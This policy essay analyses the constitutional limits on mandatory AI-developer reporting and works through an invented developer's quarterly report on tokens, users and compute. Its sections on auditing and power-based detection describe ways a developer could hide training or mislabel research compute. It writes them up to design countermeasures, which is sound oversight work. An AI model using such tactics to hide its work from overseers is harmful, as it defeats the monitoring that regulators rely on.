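A developer can challenge an American reporting law under the First and Fifth Amendments. The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, which includes a company's freedom not to speak. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and trade secrets can count as property. Neither amendment rules out mandatory reporting in general, but both limit what a law can require.

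### Three tests for compelled speech

The most lenient test comes from a dispute over a lawyer's advertisement. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, offered to represent women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, and said that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. He didn't mention that they might still owe other costs, such as court charges and payments to expert witnesses.

Ohio disciplined a lawyer for omitting information from an advertisement, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that part of his punishment in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). The Court reasoned that the Constitution protects advertising mainly because the information is useful to consumers, so an advertiser has only a "minimal" interest in withholding facts. A state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about a service if the duty is reasonably related to preventing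 deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

Courts use two stricter tests for other kinds of speech.

| Test | Where it applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Zauderer | Factual, uncontroversial commercial disclosures | A reasonable link to its aim, without undue burden |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Other commercial speech | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without going further than necessary |
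| Strict scrutiny | Non-commercial speech, if the law dictates its content | A compelling interest and no less restrictive way to serve it |

Laws rarely survive strict scrutiny, so the choice of test often decides the case.

### Conflict minerals and "ethically tainted" products

The Dodd-Frank Act required companies that report to the SEC to investigate whether minerals in their products had financed armed groups in or around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Some had to state in their SEC reports and on their websites that products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The D.C. Circuit struck down the required wording by a two-to-one vote in *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015).

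The majority held that the Zauderer test covers advertising and product labels, not annual reports. It added that the rule would fail even that test. The wording forced companies to call their own products "ethically tainted", which a company might sincerely dispute. The SEC had no proof that the rule would reduce the violence, although it expected companies to initially spend $3 billion to $4 billion to comply. Some evidence suggested that buyers were avoiding the region and putting miners out of work.

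An AI revenue report isn't an advertisement either, but the majority distinguished the minerals rule from ordinary disclosure for investors. Judge Sri Srinivasan wrote in dissent that nobody thinks ordinary securities disclosures raise a significant First Amendment problem.

The demand for proof is a bigger obstacle. If Congress said that publishing revenue would prevent AI disasters, the government would have almost no evidence to offer, since studies of disclosure have measured other things. It could much more easily defend a modest purpose, such as informing investors or showing which companies a safety law covers.

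### Content moderation on X

A 2022 California law required large social media companies to report to the state twice a year on whether and how they defined hate speech, misinformation and other categories of content. They also had to report how many posts they had flagged and acted on in each category. X sued, and in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, blocked these requirements while the case continued.

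California argued that it wanted only transparency, but the judges replied that the relevant question was "transparency into what?" A company's definition of hate speech reveals its opinion on a political dispute, so they treated the reports as non-commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny. California did not argue that the law could survive that test.

The judges blocked the requirement to report counts as well as the requirement to report definitions, because companies had to sort the counts into the disputed categories. They distinguished a Texas law that required "high-level statistics" without naming controversial topics. By the same reasoning, a requirement to report the number of a chatbot's users should be much easier to defend in court than a requirement to report the number of its hateful answers.

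The ruling gives lawmakers little help in drafting an alternative. The judges suggested that California could have required a sample of removed posts, but declined to say whether that would be constitutional. In *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024), the law professor Eric Goldman objected that an option isn't a real alternative if it might also be unconstitutional.

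### Drug revenue in Oregon

The closest precedent for reporting revenue is an Oregon law on drug prices. It requires a manufacturer to report to a state agency when the price of a drug costing at least $100 a month rises by 10 percent or more in a year. The report covers the drug's sales revenue, profit and costs, and the reasons for the increase. The agency publishes this information but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires their release.

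In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld a law requiring drug companies to report their sales revenue and explain their pricing. Judge Carlos Bea dissented in part because he thought companies should not have to explain their pricing, but he agreed with the majority that the state could require them to report sales revenue.

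The majority treated the reports as commercial speech because they gave economic information about specific products on the market. That reasoning applies well to reports of ChatGPT subscription sales but poorly to reports of compute used on a model the developer hasn't released.

The drug makers have asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. Their trade association, PhRMA (2026), objects that the judges accepted correcting "information asymmetries" as a sufficient reason for the law. The objection is serious because every company knows more about itself than the public does, so the same reason could justify almost any report. In June 2026 the justices asked the federal government whether they should take the case (Moreno, 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*). A broad ruling for the drug makers could weaken the legal basis for AI reporting too.

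### xAI's challenge over training data

California's AB 2013 is the first AI disclosure law to face a major test in court. Since January 2026, it has required developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including where the data came from, roughly how much there is and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material.

xAI, the developer of Grok, sued at the end of December 2025. It argues that the law compels speech, takes trade secrets without payment and is too vague to follow. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, xAI says that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals which data to collect. California answers that the summaries are factual product information and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to reveal.

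In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported that he also criticized xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as still finding a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, though xAI needed to show that it was likely to.

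The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, and Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by November 28, so the law remained in force. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, and a final ruling on the law could take much longer.

OpenAI and Anthropic have published fairly general summaries of their training data without suing. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, thinks that xAI's trade-secret claim would be much weaker if California accepted such summaries. But the law would then reveal less, because every developer could be equally general. Requiring a short list of defined figures would avoid this problem and leave less room to argue that the law is vague.

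Lawyers disagree most about how broadly the Zauderer test should apply. xAI wants courts to limit it to disclosures that prevent deception in advertising, or to speech that proposes a sale. Sokhansanj warns that such a limit would threaten financial, environmental and health disclosures as well as AI laws. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief supporting California, argues for relaxed review whenever a law gives people accurate information about a commercial product. The think tank AEI took the narrower view in the X case, because the advertisement in Zauderer was so different from a report on content moderation.

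### Trade secrets and government promises

The leading case on forced publication of trade secrets is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to get its pesticides approved, and objected when the law allowed the agency to publish it. The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets can be property, but held that whether the government owed Monsanto compensation for publishing the data depended on what the law said when Monsanto submitted it.

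From 1972 to 1978, the law protected data that a company had marked as trade secrets. Publishing data submitted in those years could therefore be a taking, for which Monsanto could seek compensation. The law later allowed the agency to publish such data, and Monsanto knew this when it voluntarily submitted data in return for approval to sell pesticides. Publishing that data was therefore not a taking.

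An AI law should therefore state from the start which figures the government will publish. If the law promised confidentiality and Congress later ended it, developers could demand compensation for the figures they had already submitted. Figures from before the law are also riskier to publish, a point Sokhansanj makes about AB 2013, which covers models released as far back as 2022. If the first report had to include figures for the previous two years, the regulator could keep the more sensitive ones confidential.

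Advance notice may not be a complete defense. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, the Supreme Court said that selling produce is not a special benefit that the government can grant in exchange for property. A developer could argue the same about selling software. The Ninth Circuit rejected the drug makers' trade-secret claim partly because of what companies in their industry could reasonably expect, and AI developers have been regulated for a much shorter time.

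The type of information matters too. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made public each cigarette brand's ingredients, which might have helped rivals copy the brands. Disclosing an AI developer's total revenue, by contrast, would not enable rivals to copy its models.

Exceptions for trade secrets can let companies withhold information that a disclosure law was meant to make public. By May 2020, drug makers had made 4,865 trade-secret claims in 1,112 reports to Oregon, an average of more than four per report, and the state had never published any of the information covered by those claims. California's SB 53 also lets AI developers redact trade secrets. A law requiring developers to report usage, revenue and compute could limit redactions by listing totals that must be disclosed, though a developer could still sue to avoid disclosing them.

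Companies also worry that outsiders will obtain confidential reports through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. The Supreme Court made that less likely in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked how much each store received in food stamp payments. Lower courts had required proof of substantial competitive harm before such information could be withheld. The justices rejected that requirement and held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private too.

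A federal agency that promised to keep compute reports confidential could therefore probably refuse requests for them. States have their own public records laws, so a state would need to write its own exemption. The ruling also makes it harder for journalists to check what an agency does with the reports.

### Which AI reports are safest?

Audited revenue is the safest figure to publish because it is a fact in standard units, listed companies already disclose it, and all three judges in the Oregon case accepted a similar duty. A private developer could still object that its total revenue is confidential, but that argument would be weak if the law gave clear notice and applied only to future figures. Google would have a stronger objection to publishing separate revenue for Gemini, because the split would depend on disputed accounting choices.

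Lawmakers could reduce the risk further by having developers file the figures with a regulator, which would publish them. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors how much of the money they raised went to charity. But it said the state could generally publish the financial forms that fundraisers had to file.

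Requiring companies to report user counts is nearly as safe legally if the law defines a user neutrally. In Europe, companies have mostly disputed the counting method rather than the duty to count. The legal risk rises when companies must report the number of harmful conversations by category, even though overseers need those numbers to calculate rates. A category for dangerous medical answers probably carries less legal risk than one for misinformation, since experts can judge the answers against accepted medical facts.

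Confidential reporting of total compute carries little trade-secret risk because rivals never see the figures. The applicable First Amendment test is less clear, especially for compute used on unreleased models, but a count of chip-hours expresses no political opinion. Even under strict scrutiny, the government could cite national security and argue that confidentiality limits the burden.

A requirement to publish an account of risks is the most vulnerable of the four to legal challenge, because the company has to make judgments as well as report facts. Keeping the account confidential might not be enough to save the requirement. Another California law required online businesses to assess whether their services could expose children to harmful content, and required the state to keep those assessments confidential. According to the Reporters Committee, a press freedom group, the Ninth Circuit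 still found that the requirement "falls well short" of satisfying strict scrutiny.

California's climate laws led to a similar split. One requires large companies to report their emissions, and the other requires them to describe their financial risks from climate change. In *Chamber of Commerce v. California Air Resources Board*, a trial judge in the Central District of California refused to block either law. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit blocked the law on risks, but not the one on emissions, while it considered the appeal. It didn't explain why it treated the laws differently, so the order is only weak evidence of how judges view requirements to disclose numbers and narratives.

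Supporters of AI risk reports can argue that deaths and property damage are less politically disputed than hate speech, and that leading developers already publish safety policies. Opponents can reply that people disagree sharply about whether AI could cause a catastrophe at all. A law would be safer from legal challenge if it required test results, incidents and existing safety procedures rather than the company's opinion of how dangerous its models are.

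Lawmakers who want both figures and an account of risks should put them in separate provisions and state that each stands if a court strikes down the other. In the Oregon case, the drug makers' main arguments addressed only the duty to explain price increases, but the trial judge struck down the whole reporting requirement, including the duty to report revenue. An appeals court later restored the requirement.

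## A quarterly AI report worked through

The table below is a one-page quarterly report for Larkspur, an invented developer, with invented figures in realistic proportions. At $2 per chip-hour (one chip available for one hour), Larkspur's compute costs $1.08 billion, or 54 percent of its revenue. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost 55 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

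| Larkspur (invented), 90-day quarter | Figure | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Active users | 30 million | People using its own apps in an average week |
| Business customers | 40,000 | Companies that paid Larkspur directly |
| Customers' tokens | 860 trillion | All input and output |
| Internal tokens | 240 trillion | The same, for its own staff and systems |
| Revenue | $2.0 billion | Gross |
| Compute installed | 540 million chip-hours | 250,000 chips, owned or rented |
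| Compute used | 432 million chip-hours | Chips running a job |
| Used for training | 160 million | Larkspur's own labels |
| Used for customers | 200 million | Larkspur's own labels |
| Used for internal research | 72 million | Larkspur's own labels |

Larkspur would have to write most of these definitions itself. Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a voluntary draft for companies, describes AI metrics as early-stage and sets no units for users, tokens or compute.

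### Between 160 and 860 trillion tokens

Larkspur's customers used four types of token.

| Type | Trillions |
|---|---|
| Fresh input | 150 |
| Cached input | 600 |
| Hidden reasoning | 100 |
| Visible answers | 10 |

Cached input is text the model has already processed. A software agent working on a long document may send the whole document again at every step, so the developer stores the results of the earlier processing and reuses them. Hidden reasoning is text a model generates while working towards an answer, which customers pay for but usually can't read. *CoIn* (2025), a paper on checking these charges, found that hidden reasoning is often more than ten times as long as the visible answer.

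If Larkspur counted only fresh input and visible answers, it would report 160 trillion tokens. Adding hidden reasoning brings the total to 260 trillion, and adding cached input brings it to 860 trillion.

Developers define "input tokens" differently in their technical documentation. Suppose a customer sends a request with 1,000 fresh tokens and 9,000 cached ones. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* excludes tokens read from or written to the cache, which gives 1,000 input tokens. Google Cloud includes cached tokens in its prompt count, which gives 10,000. OpenAI's input total also includes them, according to an answer on its developer forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*. A regulator who collected each company's "input tokens" would record ten times as many for Google as for Anthropic for the same request.

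Output counts have a similar problem. If a model produces 3,000 hidden tokens and a 300-token answer, OpenAI counts about 3,300 output tokens. Google counts hidden tokens in a separate field, and says its overall total covers the prompt and the response, but it's unclear whether that includes hidden reasoning. Even programmers who work with these figures get them wrong. The Zed code editor counted some Gemini tokens twice because it added cached tokens to a total that already contained them, as Syvokon explained in *Fix bug with double-counting tokens in Gemini*.

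A common definition of token usage is technically easy. Envoy's *AI token usage (proto)*, a draft format for software that routes internet traffic, converts different providers' counts into one input figure that includes cached tokens and one output figure that includes reasoning tokens. But it only rearranges the numbers providers supply, and Envoy warns that the format doesn't verify them.

A single total would still mislead, because the four types of token take very different amounts of work to process. Anthropic charges $8 per million fresh input tokens and $0.20 per million cached ones for Claude Fable 5.2. At those prices, Larkspur's 600 trillion cached tokens would cost customers the same as 15 trillion fresh ones. Larkspur should report all four types separately.

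Even with separate counts, token totals depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it said the new tokenizer could turn the same input into up to 1.35 times as many tokens. In *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, Summerville compared real traffic before and after the change and found that costs rose by 12 to 27 percent, except for short prompts. If Larkspur switched to a tokenizer that produced 20 percent more tokens, its 860 trillion tokens would become 1,032 trillion without customers sending or receiving any more text.

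Larkspur could also correct for this by rerunning the standard sample of text that a regulator could use to compare developers after every change. Anyone with access to the model could repeat the test. *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* (Willison, 2026) introduces a tool that does this for Claude models. The sample won't match every developer's mix of languages and computer code, so the adjusted figures would still be approximate.

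### Who counts as a user

Larkspur has 30 million users in an average week and 54 million in an average month. The law should specify one period, and a week is probably better because it gives less weight to people who tried the product once.

People who use Larkspur's model inside another company's product are harder to count. Suppose a tax-software company with 80 million monthly users has built the model into its product. Larkspur sees only one business customer, but its model reaches between 80 million people a month, if all of Larkspur's direct users also use the tax software, and 134 million, if none do. Finding the true number would require the two companies to match their users' identities, which would seriously intrude on privacy for a small gain in accuracy.

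The count of business customers has the same weakness. If another 12,000 companies buy Larkspur's models through cloud marketplaces, the total is between 40,000 and 52,000, depending on how many also buy directly. A reseller can also grow quickly without changing the count. Morningstar reported that token volume at Vercel, which offers Claude to software developers through its own platform, rose 59 percent in July 2026.

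Automated agents make user counts even less informative. If 6,000 of Larkspur's business customers run agents that start 400 million sessions a week, counting each of those sessions as a user would raise Larkspur's reported total from 30 million users to 430 million. Excluding agents gives a sensible count of people but misses much of the work the models do. That work could become very large. Epoch AI estimated, in a report listed in its *The finances of AI*, that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents running on frontier models at once. Tokens and chip-hours include agents' work without anyone having to decide what counts as one agent.

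### What counts as compute

Larkspur used 80 percent of its installed chip-hours, but a much smaller share of the operations its chips could theoretically have performed. If each chip can theoretically perform 10^15 operations a second, the installed chips could have performed 1.9 × 10^27 in the quarter. If busy chips sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, they performed 6.2 × 10^26, about a third of that maximum.

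Even the number of operations a developer declares can differ from the number its chips perform. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart point out that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A developer could declare a run of 10^25 operations when its chips had performed 1.5 × 10^25. Reporting chip-hours avoids this problem, but newer chips do more per hour, so Larkspur would also have to list its chip models.

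The totals also depend on which company reports the chips. Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory each use roughly half of their parent company's compute, so a figure for all of Google could be twice the figure for Google DeepMind. If one developer rents chips from another, as Anthropic does from SpaceX, both might report them. The developer running the jobs should report the chip-hours, and the owner should report how many it rented out.

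The split by purpose is the least standardized part. Larkspur's 432 million chip-hours went to six activities.

| Activity | Million chip-hours | Larkspur's label |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 30 | Training |
| Experiments and failed runs | 130 | Training |
| Models doing research on their own | 50 | Internal research |
| Coding assistants for staff | 22 | Internal research |
| Answering customers | 170 | Customer use |
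| Trials of new models on customers | 30 | Customer use |

Larkspur reports 72 million chip-hours of internal research. It could report 50 million by counting its staff's coding assistants as product work, or 232 million by including experiments and customer trials. The reported share of compute going to internal research could therefore be anywhere from 12 to 54 percent.

How the report treats experiments makes the biggest difference, and real developers spend heavily on them. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about 10 percent went to the final training runs of released models. A report covering only those runs would have left out most of the research compute.

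*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a more detailed split into seven categories: pre-training, mid-training, post-training, evaluation, experimentation, internal use of models, and use by customers. It says the main difficulty is sorting work into these categories, and warns that figures from companies with different research methods may not be comparable. Larkspur's six activities would at least let a regulator regroup the figures, which would not be possible with only three broad totals.

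### What an auditor could check

An auditor can check most of the report against records that Larkspur or its suppliers keep for other reasons.

| Line | Records to compare | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Invoices, bank receipts, cloud partners' statements | Little, once the law defines gross revenue |
| Business customers | Contracts and invoices | Companies that buy through resellers |
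| Active users | Login and server logs | People with several accounts |
| Customers' tokens | Billing meters and server logs | Hidden reasoning, free use |
| Compute installed | Chip purchases, cloud invoices, site visits | Little |
| Compute used | Job-scheduling logs, electricity bills | Small amounts of unlogged work |
| Compute by purpose | Labels in job-scheduling logs | Whether the labels are right |

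The auditor could start with the bills. Suppose customers who pay by the token used 100 trillion fresh input tokens at $2 per million, 500 trillion cached ones at $0.10 and 80 trillion output tokens at $10:

$200 million + $50 million + $800 million = $1,050 million

If invoices to those customers came to $1,000 million, Larkspur would have to show $50 million in discounts or explain the difference. This check works well for tokens that customers can count themselves, but less well for hidden reasoning, because a provider could overstate the number or generate pointless text to raise the bill. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) proposes using the question, the answer and the reported count to judge whether the hidden part is plausible. An auditor with access to Larkspur's servers could do better by recounting a random sample of the reasoning. Larkspur would need to keep that sample,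 which may contain customers' private information.

Electricity gives a rough check on compute. Assume a busy chip and its server draw 1 kilowatt, an idle one draws 0.3 kilowatts, and cooling and other equipment add 25 percent:

(432 million × 1 + 108 million × 0.3) × 1.25 = 580 million kilowatt-hours

If Larkspur had reported only 300 million busy chip-hours, the same formula would give 465 million kilowatt-hours, and the auditor would see that the meters had recorded more. But a 5 percent error in the power estimate could hide about 33 million chip-hours, slightly more than Larkspur used for its final training runs. The auditor would therefore need the job-scheduling logs, which record what each chip ran and when. The auditor could check those logs against electricity bills and chip purchases to see whether large amounts of work were missing.

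### Research on detecting hidden training

Researchers are working on ways to verify compute claims without trusting a developer's logs. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor around one AI chip's power cable and recorded the current while the chip did only declared work, such as answering questions, reading prompts or sitting idle. A program trained on those recordings then raised an alarm when the current differed from them.

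The program flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. It also detected all 188 episodes in which he inserted training between periods of declared work, typically within three seconds, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

The first recording is the weak point, because a developer who secretly trained a model during it could cause the program to treat training as normal. In one test, adding 18 periods of training to the 340 used to set the alarm level completely hid one type of disguised training. The auditor would therefore have to control what the chip was doing during the recording. The experiment also used a single chip and a model with 168 million parameters, so it isn't clear how well the method would work in a large data center.

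A meter for a whole site would be easier to install. Chips training a large model together alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested a program that looks for this rhythm in simulated power readings. The program detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. A developer could hide up to 73 percent of five-minute periods by constantly varying the work per step, but the program still caught at least 87 percent of such runs over a day. In small training experiments, this disguise nearly doubled the compute needed, or increased it even more. The results are promising, but no one has tested the method on readings from a real site with many chips.

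Both methods are meant to distinguish training from other work. Neither tests whether a model is answering a customer or helping with the developer's research. Testing for that would be much harder, because the same model does similar calculations for both.

### Research labelled as product work

Larkspur's customer-use figure would be more reliable if the law treated all compute as internal unless the developer could trace it to a request from an outside user. An auditor could randomly pick 1,000 chip-hours labelled as customer use and look for the account behind each one. If 50 had no account, about 5 percent of the customer-use total, or 10 million chip-hours, would probably be mislabelled, with a margin of error of roughly 3 million.

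This rule would clearly separate the 200 million chip-hours that served customers from the 232 million that didn't. It wouldn't show how much of the 232 million went to models doing research on their own, which a safety overseer would most like to know. It also wouldn't determine how to classify the trials on customers, which both answer real questions and produce research data, so Larkspur should report those separately.

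For the rest, the regulator would depend on labels. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests using software to classify jobs and internal chat logs, which would make the labels more consistent. But it warns that companies might understate automation because they fear government intervention, and a company that designs its own classifier could still do this. Internal token counts provide a second check. If the tokens used by research agents doubled while the chip-hours labelled as agent research stayed flat, an auditor should ask the company to explain the difference.

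Larkspur could also get around the rule by moving its research agents to a subsidiary that buys access to the model as a customer. Reported customer use would rise from 200 to 250 million chip-hours and reported internal research would fall from 72 to 22 million, although the agents would be doing the same work. Applying the rule to the whole corporate group would prevent this, but Larkspur could still pay an independent laboratory to do the research. The rule would also have to cover work done on a developer's behalf, and the auditor would have to find the contracts for that work.

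If the report counted only the chips Larkspur had on the last day of the quarter, Larkspur could understate its compute by returning 50,000 rented chips the day before. Counting chip-hours over the whole quarter prevents this. None of these checks would work well with an auditor friendly to Larkspur, so someone else should choose the auditor.

### Models that anyone can download

If Larkspur also releases the weights of a smaller model, that model may be used more on other companies' machines, where Larkspur can't count the usage, than on Larkspur's own.

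Large hosting companies can fill part of this gap. Together AI, for example, runs downloadable models from MiniMax and DeepSeek for its customers, and a host like this would normally count tokens for billing. If the law required large hosts to report tokens by model, and three of them had processed a combined 90 trillion tokens on Larkspur's model, a regulator would know that total use was at least that high.

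That figure should stay separate from Larkspur's own count, because it leaves out everyone who runs the model privately. Those users may include the people a safety regulator worries about most. Foreign hosts might not report either. Download counts wouldn't help much, since one download can serve millions of people or none.

### The risks of publishing compute details

A full compute report would help thieves and saboteurs as well as regulators. An attacker could use a list of sites, with each site's chip count and the dates of training runs, to work out where the most valuable model weights were likely to be and when an interruption would do the most damage. Rivals could infer a developer's research priorities from how it split its compute by purpose. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* rates this information as highly sensitive and notes that many frontier developers stopped disclosing their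 pre-training compute in 2024.

Larkspur could safely publish its total chip-hours if it rounded them and waited a quarter. A reader would learn that it had used about 430 million chip-hours, but not where or when. Delay makes the figure less useful to investors and does little to protect a data center that is visible from the road.

A government database of confidential reports from every frontier developer would attract spies. The regulator should collect totals by purpose and leave site-level records with the developer, where auditors can inspect them. This would make a single catastrophic leak less likely, but inspections would take longer and officials would have to request the records in an emergency.

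### Which lines to collect

| Line | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gross revenue | Public | Auditors already check it, and it reveals little about how to build a model |
| Weekly users and direct business customers | Public | Companies already advertise similar counts, but in different units |
| Customers' tokens by type | Public | Totals show growth in use without revealing costs or individual customers |
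| Total chip-hours installed and used | Public, rounded and a quarter late | Shows the scale of a developer without revealing when or where it trains |
| Compute by purpose and internal tokens | Confidential | Reveals research strategy, and is most useful to officials who can ask questions |
| Tokens by reseller or host | Confidential | Reveals other companies' business |
| Number of agents | Not worth collecting | One program can start thousands, and tokens already include their work |
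| People reached through other companies' products | Not worth collecting | Nobody can remove duplicates without matching identities |
| Downloads of model weights | Not worth collecting | They don't show how much anyone uses the model |
| Theoretical maximum operations | Not worth collecting | A regulator can estimate them from chip models and chip-hours |

The nearest comparison for the cost is the abandoned federal compute rule, which would have cost each company about $670,000 a year even if the work had taken ten times as long as the Commerce Department expected. Larkspur's report covers more than that rule did, so $670,000 is a reasonable guess for preparing a year's four reports.

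The audit would probably cost more. If it took 10,000 hours at $400 an hour, the yearly total would be about $4.7 million, or 0.06 percent of Larkspur's revenue at its current rate of $8 billion a year. Setting up the job labels would add a one-time cost. These are rough guesses, because no existing duty requires an audit quite like this one. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, the same yearly total would be nearly 1 percent of revenue. A regulator could reasonably require only one audit a year for smaller developers, with a smaller sample.
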